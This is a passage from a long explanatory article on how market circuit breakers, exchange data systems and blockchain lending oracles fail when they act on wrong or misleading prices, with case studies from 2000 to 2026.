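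US regulators have had to set thresholds without knowing whether halts calm markets or make falls worse. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee suggested raising the 7% threshold to 10%, citing signs that selling in China had intensified near the threshold there. The MWCB Working Group rejected this after the four halts of March 2020, noting that the index fell further after each halt but never reached 13%, so prices had not settled at either the 7% or the 13% threshold. This shows where the falls ended, but little about whether people hurried to sell just before the halts. The group lacked the data to draw a conclusion about the 20% threshold, which is the only one that closes the US market for the day and so the one where the length of the halt should matter most.

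### Triggering on volatility

Triggering halts by volatility instead of price might reduce the problem. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) models investors who constantly estimate the chance of a halt and whose estimates affect the price. In the model, when the halt depended on the price level, the existence of the breaker alone drew the price towards the trigger and increased volatility before a halt. Volatility increased less when the halt depended on a preset level of volatility.

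This is a theoretical result, and the researchers call it a first step. A volatility trigger would also miss some falls. If it measured how widely price changes vary around their average, it would register no volatility in a share losing exactly 1% every minute. It would still depend on the price feed, so a burst of wrong prices could trip it. Hui Chen, one of the researchers behind the equilibrium model, also doubts that price alone is a good trigger. According to Vereckey, Chen wants regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading, and saw no obvious signs of it before the halts of March 2020.

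### China, January 2016

China's main share index, the CSI 300, fell 45% between June and August 2015. In response, the China Securities Regulatory Commission introduced a market-wide breaker on January 1, 2016. A move of 5% in either direction from the previous close stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% stopped it for the rest of the day.

Both halts came on January 4, the first trading day. The index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m., and less than seven minutes after trading resumed it was down 7%. The next morning the regulator's spokesman defended the breaker in answers printed in Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明 回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016). He argued that the halts provided a cooling-off period, restrained program trading and gave exchanges time to deal with technical faults, but said the market needed time to adapt.

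On January 7 the index reached the 5% threshold at about 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the open. Trading resumed 15 minutes later and lasted about two minutes. HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) puts the start of the final halt at 9:58. Nearly 2,000 stocks closed at the lowest price their daily limits allowed, according to the reporter 唐 (2016).

The official figures also show a lag in the data. The Shanghai exchange reported that the index was actually down 5.38% and 7.21% when trading stopped. According to 唐, the exchange explained that the index combined prices from two exchanges, and that calculating and transmitting it and stopping the trading systems all took time. Some trades went through as late as 9:43:02 and 9:59:09.

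That evening the regulator suspended the breaker. It said the breaker was not the main cause of the slump but admitted that it had done more harm than good. In a statement quoted in Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the regulator blamed a "magnet effect" that led investors to sell as the index approached the thresholds. Share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since December 31, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

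The selling probably had other causes besides the breaker. A temporary restriction on share sales by large shareholders was due to expire on January 8, and rumours spread that huge sales would follow. The regulator denied the rumours on January 5 and issued new limits on such sales just after trading ended on January 7. Even so, the market fell from one threshold to the next within minutes on both days, as the magnet effect predicts.

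Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the thresholds were too low and too close together. After the pause on January 7, anyone who still held shares knew that a further drop of about 1.6 percentage points would stop them selling until the next day, and they had 15 minutes to prepare their sell orders. The US thresholds of October 1997 worked out at almost the same levels as China's, about 4.5% and 7%, and the MWCB Working Group reports a view that having them so close together may have added to the selling between those halts. Today's US thresholds of 7% and 13% are much further apart, and neither closes the market for the day. Hui Chen argues that China needed wider thresholds than the US because its market is normally more volatile.

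### August 24, 2015

In the US failure of August 24, 2015, the market-wide breaker did not trip, but trading in individual securities paused more than a thousand times.

Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces an SEC research note on a market open that followed overnight falls in share prices around the world. The S&P 500 fund SPY was down 7.8% by 9:35 a.m., and the shares it held were down about 8% at their lowest. But the official index never showed a fall of more than 5.2%, because its provider generally used only prices from each share's home exchange and filled in Friday's closing price for any share that had not yet opened there. At 9:35, only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange had opened. An index based on live prices would have passed the 7% threshold for a market-wide halt, so stale data probably prevented the halt from triggering.

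The LULD bands for single securities had the opposite problem. In the New York Stock Exchange report *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) counted 1,278 pauses that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. Of these pauses, 1,061 were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds.

A fund's price stays close to the value of the shares it holds because traders profit from any gap. When the fund is cheaper than its holdings, they buy the fund and sell the shares, which requires current share prices and the ability to sell. That morning, many shares had not opened, others were paused, and short selling (selling borrowed shares) was restricted in more than 2,000 securities. Many funds' prices stopped tracking the value of their holdings, and 320 exchange-traded products fell more than 20% below their previous close.

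Missing share prices were only one cause. QQQ, a fund that holds Nasdaq-listed shares, traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37, even though all of those shares had opened at 9:30. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy trace the pauses to a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of standing offers.

Some of that withdrawal may have come from private circuit breakers. Wilson and colleagues think market makers' programs probably shut down because they misclassified the extreme prices as data feed errors. Programs designed to profit from gaps of a few hundredths of a percent were suddenly receiving prices with gaps at least ten times larger than any before. The prices were real, as were the negative oil prices that a broker's systems rejected in 2020, but here the false trips removed buyers just when they were needed.

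Other market makers held back because they feared the safety rules. With the index's fall approaching 7%, they worried that a market-wide halt would leave them holding shares for longer than planned. They also worried that exchanges would cancel trades at extreme prices. A firm that bought 100 shares at $96 and sold them at $96.10 would make $10. If the exchange then cancelled only the purchase, and the price had risen to $103, the firm would lose $690. In the end, exchanges cancelled very few trades.

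LULD applies to each security separately, which works well when one share has a problem. When the whole market falls, each pause removes a price that traders need to value other assets. Protective equipment on a power grid can do similar harm by tripping in many places at once. Wilson and colleagues suggested studying a market-wide halt triggered by the number of paused securities, but US market-wide halts still depend on the index alone.

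### Reopening

Many securities on August 24 could not restart properly. Seventy-nine of them paused at least five times each, for a total of 552 pauses. More than 60% of the day's pauses came as prices were rising. In 2015 the price bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day, so a security could fall quickly after the open and then had to recover through narrower bands. One market maker described this as "elevator down" and "stairs up". Fifty pauses occurred at exactly 9:45, when the bands narrowed.

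Bad reference prices made things worse. If a security opened without a trade, LULD used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer as the reference price. Suppose a fund worth $40 opened with a bid of $10 and an offer of $50. The midpoint would be $30, and with bands of 20% the fund could not trade above $36, so buyers offering a fair price would cause a pause. Exchanges had noticed the problem before August 24. Their analysis suggested that using the previous day's close instead would prevent 80–90% of such pauses. LULD now uses that close, and it no longer doubles the bands at the open.

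Exchanges could also resume trading before they had received new price bands. On August 24 this allowed 4,059 trades outside the bands in 453 securities, usually within a few milliseconds of an open or a restart. At the time, other exchanges could restart trading in a share ten minutes into a pause even if its listing exchange was not ready.

The SEC approved new restart rules in January 2017 (Federal Register, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment*, 2017). A pause now lasts until the listing exchange has reopened the share, and no exchange may resume trading without price bands. One participant in the New York Stock Exchange's review had asked for "not a time-based halt but a liquidity-based halt", and the new rule comes closer to that.

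The rules make an exception if a technical fault prevents the listing exchange from reopening. Other exchanges may then resume trading the share after at least ten minutes, using the band that triggered the pause as the new reference price. For the first 30 seconds the bands are three times their normal width, which allows for price changes since the pause began.

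## What happens when the market's own data is wrong?

Exchanges calculate price bands and halt thresholds from market data. If that data is wrong, a breaker may stop trading in a share whose price is normal, or let through a trade at an absurd price. News hoaxes cause a different problem, because the price feed stays accurate.

### August 22, 2013: a feed that stopped

On August 22, 2013, the Nasdaq-run central processor that combined all the exchanges' quotes and trades in Nasdaq-listed shares failed. In a statement quoted in WatersTechnology's *Nasdaq Apologizes for Trading Disruption, Cites NYSE as Catalyst*, Nasdaq traced the failure to a rival exchange, NYSE Arca, which had connected and disconnected more than 20 times. While trying to reconnect, Arca sent bursts of more than 26,000 quote updates a second through each port. Nasdaq had tested the processor up to 10,000, and Arca's usual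 peak was below 1,000. The overload also exposed a software flaw that kept the backup from taking over.

A price-based breaker could not have responded, because no new price arrived to cross a threshold. Nasdaq's staff decided to halt all Nasdaq-listed shares on every exchange. The exchanges still worked, and firms that bought data directly from them could see current prices when other investors could not. Nasdaq's chief executive, Bob Greifeld, gave this unequal access as the reason for the halt, according to Markets Media's *Flash Freeze*. Angel (2013), a finance professor on the boards of two competing exchanges, agreed with the decision in *Lessons learned from the NASDAQ Glitch*. Angel added that traders withdraw when they doubt their data, as they had in the Flash Crash, so continued trading could have caused another such crash.

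Halt notices normally travel through the processor too, so the fault also delayed news of the halt. Angel reports that the feed effectively stopped at 12:03 p.m. and that some venues kept trading after Nasdaq had called the halt. The exchanges cancelled trades made after 12:23:31, including more than 2,800 in Nasdaq 100 shares. The options exchange MIAX (2013) cancelled trades from 12:18 onwards, but the heading and text of its notice gave different end times.

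Engineers repaired the processor within 30 minutes, but preparing to reopen took nearly three more hours. According to Mondo Visione's *Nasdaq Halts Trading In Stocks And Options* (2013), Nasdaq cleared the stale quotes and planned to reopen one stock first, with 15 minutes of quoting before trading. The other stocks followed at 3:25 p.m. This staged reopening resembles the half-open state of a software circuit breaker. The halt cut the day's trading in Nasdaq-listed shares by more than 40%, according to an NYSE Arca filing (Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness*, 2013).

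Nasdaq afterwards committed to disconnecting any single exchange that flooded the processor, in effect a manual circuit breaker for the feed itself. In the UTP Plan (2021), the exchanges proposed formal rules for halting trading when a processor fails or falls behind. The exchange that lists a share would decide whether to halt it. A delay would have to be "material" and unlikely to end soon, but the rules set no numeric threshold. The halt would take effect when the exchange declared it, even if the notice did not get through, and the exchange would then have to announce it through its own data feeds, a public website or status messages.

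### January 24, 2023: the missing auctions

Nearly ten years later, a few thousand meaningless quotes led the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) to skip most of its opening auctions. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) describes the night before. NYSE staff had switched on the backup trading system for maintenance. When they finished, they mistakenly sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off, and left the backup running. An automatic check failed at about 11 p.m., partly because of this mistake. Staff blamed the failure on unfinished maintenance and marked the check as passed.

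At 1:01 a.m. the main and backup systems were both trying to connect to the central processor. The backup connected first for 2,824 of the 3,421 NYSE-listed securities and sent a leftover quote for each, with a price and quantity of zero. The processor published these quotes, and NYSE's own data system read them back in. NYSE's software treated any published NYSE quote as proof that the opening auction had happened.

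Staff noticed the duplicate systems, shut down the backup at 1:48 a.m. and restarted the main one. The restart erased the false records, but the main system then reloaded them from the data system, which nobody had cleared. By about 3:33 a.m. staff believed they had solved the problem.

At 9:30 a.m. the 2,824 securities went straight into ordinary trading. Orders meant only for the auction were cancelled, and the first match among the remaining orders set the reference price for the LULD bands. Suppose a share is worth $50 but two leftover orders match at $40. With 5% bands, the share can trade only between $38 and $42. Buyers elsewhere would pay $49 but cannot bid above $42, and after 15 seconds at the band, trading in the share pauses.

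An error of this kind paused trading in 84 securities almost immediately. NYSE staff investigated and correctly confirmed that quotes had stayed at the bands long enough to justify each pause, but they had checked only the breaker's logic, not its reference price. At 9:48 the exchange announced that all its systems were working normally. It discovered at 10:09 that some securities had missed their auctions, and at 10:53 it still did not know how many.

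Something really was wrong, so the pauses weren't exactly false trips. They also helped, because each one ended in an auction that gave the share a proper price. But they affected only 3% of the securities that had missed an auction, and no pause alerted anyone to the other 2,740.

The false prices also triggered automatic restrictions on short selling in 81 securities that fell by 10% or more. NYSE cancelled more than 4,000 trades and paid member firms over $5.77 million for their losses, and the SEC later fined it $9 million. According to Markets Media (2023), NYSE also marked about 1,369 trades as aberrant so that they would not count towards the day's high or low prices.

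NYSE has since changed the software to keep its own record of which auctions have taken place. This seems the most important of its repairs, because the exchange had been relying on an outside feed to learn whether its own auctions had happened. When its stray quotes came back through that feed, they looked like confirmation.

### June 3, 2024: the wrong bands

In the 2024 failure, the central processor for NYSE-listed shares published faulty price bands. Its operator blamed a new software release and switched to a second data centre that still ran the old version, according to a statement quoted by The Stack. The faulty bands may have affected shares that paused between 9:30 and 10:27 a.m. *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%* (Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke, 2024) reports about 40 erroneous halts.

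At about 9:50 a.m., the price of Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, the most expensive on any US exchange, fell from roughly $622,000 to $185 within seconds. Berkshire is in LULD's second tier, with bands of 10%, so LULD should have blocked any trade below about $560,000. The same software fault therefore seems to have caused false trips in some shares and a missed trip in Berkshire.

Faulty bands explain why the exchange did not block a trade at $185, but they may not explain why the price fell that far, since a seller would normally have used up all the higher bids first. The trader Joe Saluzzi raised this objection the same day, in a post reproduced in Markets Media's *NYSE Equities* (2024).

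NYSE halted Berkshire for nearly two hours, and the reopening caused a second disruption. Galik (2024), in *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024*, describes how news of the $185 price spread on social media during the halt. Many small investors sent in market orders, which are orders to buy at any available price, apparently hoping to pay $185. The exchange had not yet cancelled the false trades, so $185 was still the last displayed price. When trading resumed at 11:35:54, these orders pushed the price to $648,000 and then, within 98 seconds, to $741,971.39. A few seconds later it dropped by more than $100,000.

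By then the bands were apparently correct, but they did little to stop the surge. Just after a reopening, the reference price is based on very few trades and follows the market closely. The reference price had to rise only about 4% above the reopening price to put a trade at $741,971 within the 10% band.

A simple check on the investors' side would have worked better. The share-trading agent from the first section would have refused to order, because $185 was far more than 10% below its hourly average. A limit order, which sets a maximum price, would also have stopped investors from paying $741,971 for a share they hoped to buy for $185.

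Fortune (2024) reports that the exchange cancelled the Berkshire trades at or below $603,718.30. That is about 3% below the pre-fault price. Brokers also asked the exchanges to cancel the trades at the top of the surge, which were up to 19% above the pre-fault price, but the exchanges refused because those trades were within the published bands. Interactive Brokers took over many of its customers' purchases and lost about $48 million, according to its *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024).

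Galik has a stake in the complaint, but one part of it is persuasive. If NYSE had removed the $185 trades from the record before reopening, many buyers would probably have withdrawn their orders. NYSE removed them shortly before 4 p.m., more than four hours after trading resumed. Galik also proposes that after a system fault the exchange should include the last sound price in the reference price and reduce that price's weight to zero over five to ten minutes. This would have slowed the surge, but it would also hold back the price of a share when important news had come out during the halt.

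### Hoaxes on a working feed

On August 25, 2000, several news organisations repeated a forged press release attributed to the technology company Emulex. The release said that the chief executive had resigned, the SEC was investigating and the company was lowering its reported earnings. According to the SEC's *Mark S. Jakob*, the share price fell from $103.94 to $43.00 in 16 minutes, as 2.3 million shares traded. The forger, a former employee of the newswire that distributed the release, had bet that the price would fall and made over $54,000.

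A news service had published the headline at 10:13 a.m. Eastern time, 7:13 a.m. at Emulex's offices in California. The SEC reports that Nasdaq halted trading in the share at 10:29, after Emulex told it that the release was false, and that the share closed at $105.75. Nasdaq's rules let its staff halt trading so that important news can spread. The company's message triggered the halt, and the fall in price was not enough by itself to stop trading.

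Today's price bands would probably have triggered a pause sooner. Emulex lost an average of 5.4% a minute, more than the 2% or 4% needed to reach the bands. A pause would have given people time to check the story, but it lasts only five minutes unless the listing exchange extends it. If nobody had exposed the forgery by then, shareholders who believed it could have gone on selling.

The market drop after a hoax on April 23, 2013 was too small and too short to trigger any market-wide circuit breaker. At 1:07 p.m., hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow fell about 1%, and the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The drop lasted about three minutes. The AP announced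 at 1:12 p.m. that the tweet was false (Associated Press, 2013), and prices quickly recovered. Some traders blamed automatic trading for the speed of the fall and rebound, Daily Maverick reported.

A threshold low enough to catch a 1% fall in the index would halt the market on many ordinary days. It would also have done little good here, because the denial came within five minutes and a market-wide halt lasts fifteen.

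False good news can move prices just as far. On April 7, 2025, as stocks fell steeply over new US tariffs, a false headline claimed that the president was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. It spread from social media to financial television and a news agency. The S&P 500 swung from a loss of more than 4% to a gain of more than 3%, then fell back when the White House called the report fake, all within roughly half an hour. Market-wide halts in the US apply only to falls, so no rise could have triggered one.

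Two days later the president did announce a 90-day pause for most countries, and the index closed up 9.5%. Prices had also jumped on Monday, when almost the same headline was false, so a price trigger could not distinguish the two cases. The useful evidence came from the organisations that the stories were about or whose name the hackers had used, namely Emulex, the Associated Press and the White House. A trader who waited for their confirmation would have avoided the false reports but acted late on the true one.

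When sellers act faster, there is less time to deny a false report or pause trading. Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which AI agents received a fake headline, and the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) pause did not start in any of the 300 runs.

### Cancelling trades

Exchanges can correct some of these errors afterwards because money and shares don't change hands until a trade settles. Settlement now happens one business day after the trade, and took longer before May 2024. Until settlement, the trade is mainly a record of what the two parties owe each other. The exchange can identify both parties, and its rules require them to accept a cancellation.

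Exchanges can cancel trades that qualify as "clearly erroneous". For shares above $50 during regular hours, a trade normally qualifies only if its price is at least 3% away from a reference price. But when LULD bands are in force, exchanges generally cannot cancel a trade that took place inside them. Market makers can therefore better predict whether their trades will stand. Some had held back on August 24, 2015, partly because they feared cancellations.

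Cancellation depends on the same bands as the breaker, so a band that is too wide or in the wrong place may both let a bad trade through and protect it from being undone. In Berkshire's case, the 3% test would have put even the reopening price of $648,000 in doubt. Galik wants exchanges to be able to cancel trades inside the bands in extraordinary circumstances, perhaps only when most exchanges agree. The events of June 2024 support an exception after a known system fault, but they support wider discretion less strongly, because it would make traders less sure that any trade in a turbulent market would stand.

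Cancellation is also a poor remedy for hoaxes. In the Associated Press case the index moved only about 1%, so most trades would have been well inside a 3% limit. More fundamentally, the rules deal with wrong prices, and anyone who sold on a forged story usually got the real market price at that moment. Wang and Saxena describe the actions of financial AI agents as irreversible, which is true of nearly all trades, although exchanges occasionally cancel a few thousand.

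An exchange can delete a trade from its records, but it cannot reverse a halt, because it cannot give investors back the time when they were unable to sell. When NYSE said in June 2024 that it would consider cancelling the halts caused by faulty bands, Angel publicly asked how anyone could do that after the event.

Many other automated actions cannot be cancelled afterwards. Nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it, or put back a chemical that a valve has released, and most blockchains have no operator who can reverse a payment. For actions like these, the data must be checked before the system acts. Sometimes the system's owner can create a delay like the one before settlement, for example by holding large payments for an hour before sending them. The delay helps only if the payments are checked during that hour, either by a person or against an independent source of data.

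## How do blockchain lending programs protect themselves from a false price?

A blockchain lending program lends out depositors' cryptocurrency against collateral. It gets the collateral's price from an oracle, a service that supplies outside data to blockchain programs. When the oracle reports a low enough price, the program lets other users seize the collateral at once. No person reviews the decision, nobody can normally reverse it, and the blockchain keeps a public record of every loss. Lending programs therefore show unusually clearly what happens when an automated system acts on bad data. Their designers have tried most of the obvious defences, and several of these defences have failed, costing users millions of dollars.

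### How liquidation works

Arora and colleagues set out the standard rule in Arora, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SecPLF*. A loan is safe as long as

c ≥ ε × l,

where c is the value of the collateral, l is the value of the loan and ε is the ratio the program requires. If ε is 1.25, somebody who owes $100 must keep at least $125 of collateral in the program. Below that, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral worth slightly more in return. This is a liquidation, and the extra collateral is the liquidator's bonus. The bonus pays outsiders to watch every loan, which they do with fast automated programs.

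If the reported price of the collateral is too low, solvent borrowers lose their collateral. If it is too high, someone can borrow more than the collateral is worth and never repay, leaving depositors with the loss. Errors in the price of the borrowed asset have the opposite effects.

*Ormer* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker can create a false price with a flash loan. This kind of loan needs no collateral because the blockchain cancels the whole transaction unless the borrower repays within it. In the paper's example, an attacker borrows 10,000 units of token A and spends them all on token B in a small market, which raises B's price from 10 A to 100 A. A lending program that reads its price from that market then lends the attacker 12,000 A against the overpriced B. The attacker repays the flash loan, keeps 2,000 A and abandons the collateral. *Ormer* cites records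 of 36 flash-loan attacks that together cost more than $418 million. Because the attack takes a single transaction, nobody has time to pause the lending program partway through.

### Many reporters, one price

Oracles can protect against a single bad source by collecting prices from many independent reporters and publishing the median, or middle value. With nine reporters, one absurd price has little effect on the median, and an attacker has to corrupt five reporters to control it.

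The oracle also needs a rule for when to publish. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (Xiong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes the two common arrangements. In Chainlink, the largest oracle network, reporters publish a new price when it has moved by more than a set percentage (0.3% for the *XVS / USD* feed, for example) or when a set time, called the heartbeat, has passed. In Pyth, a rival network, users fetch a signed price when they need one.

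A lending program can use the feed's heartbeat to set a maximum age for prices. If the heartbeat is one hour and the latest price is 70 minutes old, the feed has probably failed, and the program should refuse to act on that price. A limit of ten minutes would cause false trips, because a healthy feed can go most of an hour without an update while the price barely moves.

In 2020 Compound, one of the largest lending programs, relied on a single account to report each price instead of using a median, according to a July audit of its price system by the security firm OpenZeppelin (2020). The reported prices came from the exchange Coinbase Pro. The only check was that a price could not differ too much from the price on Uniswap, an exchange that runs on a blockchain.

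On November 26, 2020, the price of DAI, a token designed to be worth $1, briefly rose to $1.30 on Coinbase Pro. Borrowers who owed DAI appeared to owe 30% more, and many no longer had enough collateral. The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations* (2020) put the liquidated collateral at $88.4 million and rejected another tracker's figure of $103 million as inaccurate. The liquidations affected 124 users. According to Bitpush, the lending program Compound compared the Coinbase price with a Uniswap average and allowed a gap of up to 20%, but DAI had risen on Uniswap too, so the check did not block the false price.

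Whether the price was false is debatable, since people really did pay $1.30. Slides on the website of the BIS, an organisation of central banks, leave open whether somebody manipulated the price. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, told The Block that some users thought the program had worked flawlessly, while others thought it was badly designed because it relied on one exchange. The critics have the better case, because a borrower's debt had not really grown by 30% if DAI was available for about $1 elsewhere.

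Compound's users voted down a first compensation plan by a wide margin, according to Decentralise's *Compound's Reimbursement Proposal Fails*. A later proposal, Compound's *Distribute DAI to Users Affected in the DAI Liquidations* (2021), passed. It refunded the 8% liquidation penalty on 85.2 million DAI of repaid loans, or about 6.8 million DAI.

Oracle errors still cause wrongful liquidations. On September 4, 2026, the oracle Pragma briefly sent wrong prices to Vesu, a smaller lending program. Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026) reports that the error affected 47 loans. Vesu said its own code had worked as intended. Compound's code had also worked as intended.

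### Averaging over time

A lending program can also smooth out brief errors with a time-weighted average price, which counts each price in proportion to how long it lasted. If the price drops by a fraction d and stays there for t minutes of a window of T minutes, the average drops by

d × t / T.

A false 50% drop that lasts one minute lowers a 30-minute average price by only about 1.7%. But after a real and lasting 50% drop, the average is down only 25% at 15 minutes and takes the full half hour to catch up.

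Attackers can exploit this delay. If a token has really fallen from $100 to $50 and a program lends up to 80% of the average price, anyone can buy the token for $50 and borrow more than $50 against it. This remains possible until the average falls to $62.50, which takes 22.5 minutes.

The delay also makes liquidations late. For example, a borrower owes $100 against collateral worth $150, the collateral loses $1.50 of value every minute, and the program starts liquidating when it values the collateral at $125. If it uses the latest price, it starts after about 17 minutes. If it uses a 30-minute average, it starts after about 32 minutes, when the collateral is actually worth about $102. Liquidators who receive an 8% bonus would need $108 of collateral to repay the whole loan, so the program can no longer recover all its money. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees*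 (2026) points out that programs that use averages usually have to lend less against the same collateral to allow for the lag.

Averages also protect less against false rises than against false falls. A price can't fall by more than 100%, so one false minute can lower a 30-minute average by at most 3.3%. Rises have no limit, and one minute at 16 times the normal price raises the average by 50%. Someone borrowing against worthless collateral needs a false rise.

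Taking the median over time solves that problem, because a one-minute spike has almost no effect on it, however high the spike. However, a real 50% drop does not show for the first 15 minutes and then shows in full. Medians are also expensive to calculate on a blockchain, where storage costs money. Bai and colleagues put the cost of reading one at about three times that of an average. Their method estimates the median without storing every price, and blends a short window with a long one to reduce the delay. On exchange prices from 2022 and 2023, it had a 15.3% smaller average error than a time-weighted average and about half the delay.

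### Minimum and maximum prices

An oracle can refuse to report a price outside preset limits. Chainlink set a minimum price for LUNA, a token linked to TerraUSD, a supposedly stable currency. According to Fortune (2022), LUNA reached a record $119 in April 2022 and was almost worthless by mid-May.

According to Venus Protocol, a lending program that accepted LUNA as collateral, the LUNA price feed reached its minimum of $0.107 at about 09:20 UTC on May 12 and stayed there while the market price kept falling. Venus's staff noticed four hours later, when LUNA was trading at about one cent, and paused the whole program at about 15:15. By then, users had borrowed against overvalued LUNA and left a shortfall that Venus put at about $14.2 million. Outside estimates were somewhat lower.

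When LUNA's market price was one cent, $1,000 worth of it counted as $10,700 of collateral. A program that lent half the value of the collateral would have lent $5,350 against it.

Chainlink called the minimum a circuit breaker and said it had tripped automatically, according to The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol*. It was meant to protect users from flash crashes and manipulation. But it stopped the price updates without stopping the lending that relied on them, so Venus kept lending at a stale price. A breaker on a data feed is dangerous unless every program that reads the feed can detect that it has tripped.

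A simple fix is for the program to treat a price at the minimum as missing, but not everyone adopted it. More than a year later, CodeHawks' *Chainlink will return the wrong price for asset* (2023), a report from a code-auditing contest, found the same weakness in another program.

Venus promised to add a fallback oracle that would take over if the main feed stopped or if the two prices differed too much. A market with no second feed would pause automatically. This would have helped with LUNA, because the main feed had visibly stopped. But when two live feeds disagree, the difference shows that one is wrong but not which one.

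### Caps on price changes

A program can limit how far the price may move from its last recorded value, instead of fixing a minimum and a maximum. Arora and colleagues propose setting that limit at the smallest distortion from which an attacker could profit, so that an attack is unprofitable. This method is suited to stopping flash-loan attacks because they have to distort the price within one transaction. Xiong and colleagues combine averaging with an adaptive circuit breaker. In their simulations, this reduced the price distortion caused by an attack from 55.56% to less than 5%.

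Aave, another large lending program, has capped price rises for tokens such as wstETH for about two years. wstETH represents ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) that its owner has locked up to earn interest. The exchange rate between wstETH and a related token, stETH, rises slowly as interest builds up, so a sudden jump suggests manipulation. Aave starts from a past exchange rate, adds the most growth judged plausible since that date, and accepts no rate above the result.

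On March 10, 2026, this cap caused the kind of error it was meant to prevent. Chaos Labs, which ran the system, published a *Post-Mortem* that reports Aave valued wstETH about 2.85% below its true rate. Nobody had updated the past exchange rate used to calculate the cap for over a year. A program tried to raise it from 1.1572 to 1.2282, the true rate seven days earlier, but another safeguard limited increases to 3% every three days, so it stopped at 1.1919. The date attached to the rate had no such limit and moved to seven days earlier. Aave therefore allowed for only seven days of growth from a rate that was too low, which set the cap at about 1.1939.

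An error that small would not have affected most loans, but these borrowers had very little margin because Aave lets people borrow unusually large amounts when the prices of the collateral and the borrowed asset normally move together. Liquidators seized about 10,938 wstETH, worth roughly $26 million, from 34 accounts. They made about 499 ether from the error, of which Aave soon recovered 141.5. According to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026), Aave's treasury would contribute up to 345 more ether to compensate the borrowers.

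The *Post-Mortem* by LlamaRisk, another firm that advises Aave, adds that this was the first update from a newly deployed automated "Risk Agent". Rekt's *Aave* reports that the update took effect one block after submission, with no human review. LlamaRisk argues that a simulation would have caught the error, and that even checking that the new cap was above the current exchange rate would have been enough. Chaos Labs has said it will add such a check, but maintains that the design was sound and that the fault lay in how the parts fitted together. This understates the problem, because each limit behaved as its programmers intended and the two together still produced a false price.

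### Real prices that mislead

None of these defences works well if the market price is misleading. In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending program on the Solana blockchain. Eisenberg used two accounts to take both sides of a large bet on Mango's own token, MNGO, then bought enough MNGO on other exchanges to raise its price more than tenfold. One account then had a large paper profit, and the program let Eisenberg borrow other people's deposits against it.

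The oracle accurately reported the prices buyers had paid. Taking a median over several exchanges would not have helped much if Eisenberg was buying on most of them. Averaging the price over a long period would have made the attack more expensive, since he would have had to keep the price high for longer. A limit on the total amount users can borrow against a thinly traded token is more reliable, because it still applies when the price is completely wrong.

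The crash of October 10, 2025 shows how a real price on one exchange can mislead that exchange's own systems. Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, is a company, but it liquidates customers' positions automatically, much as blockchain lending programs do. At 20:50 UTC President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, and cryptocurrency prices plunged, with bitcoin and ether reaching their lows at around 21:20. Galaxy's *Crypto's Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* puts total liquidations over the next day at more than $19 billion, the most on record.

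Soon afterwards USDe, a token designed to be worth $1, started to fall on Binance. It reached about $0.65, though its issuer was still redeeming it as normal and it traded close to $1 on most other exchanges. Two tokens backed by locked-up cryptocurrency fell 80–90% below the value of their backing. Binance valued collateral using its own market prices, according to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* So it counted 100,000 USDe of collateral as $65,000, even though the tokens were worth about $100,000 elsewhere.

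Binance paid about $283 million to customers who had used the three tokens as collateral, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). Two days later, Binance announced another $300 million for customers whose positions had been forcibly liquidated, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025).

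People still dispute how much of the wider crash Binance's prices caused. The founder of OKX, a competing exchange, blamed Binance for encouraging customers to borrow heavily against USDe. Binance blamed the tariff news, heavy borrowing and a lack of buyers. In a report covered by Cryptonewz (2026), it said that about 75% of liquidations had happened before its price indices went wrong. Binance has an interest in this conclusion, but other evidence supports it. The investor Haseeb Qureshi, who the day after the crash had called Binance's oracle poorly implemented, pointed out that USDe fell only on Binance while liquidations happened everywhere (quoted in Cryptonewz's *Founder of OKX, one of the biggest crypto exchanges*, 2026). Galaxy, which has a financial interest in Binance, also places the main crash before the fall in USDe. Binance's faulty valuations probably made the crash worse for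 its own customers but did not start it.

Aave avoided the problem by valuing USDe the same as USDT, another dollar token, whatever USDe's market price. Binance has since added redemption values to its price indices and set a soft minimum price for USDe. Galaxy warns that this replaces one risk with another. If USDe's issuer really failed, a program that assumed a price of $1 would keep lending against a collapsing token, as Venus did with LUNA.

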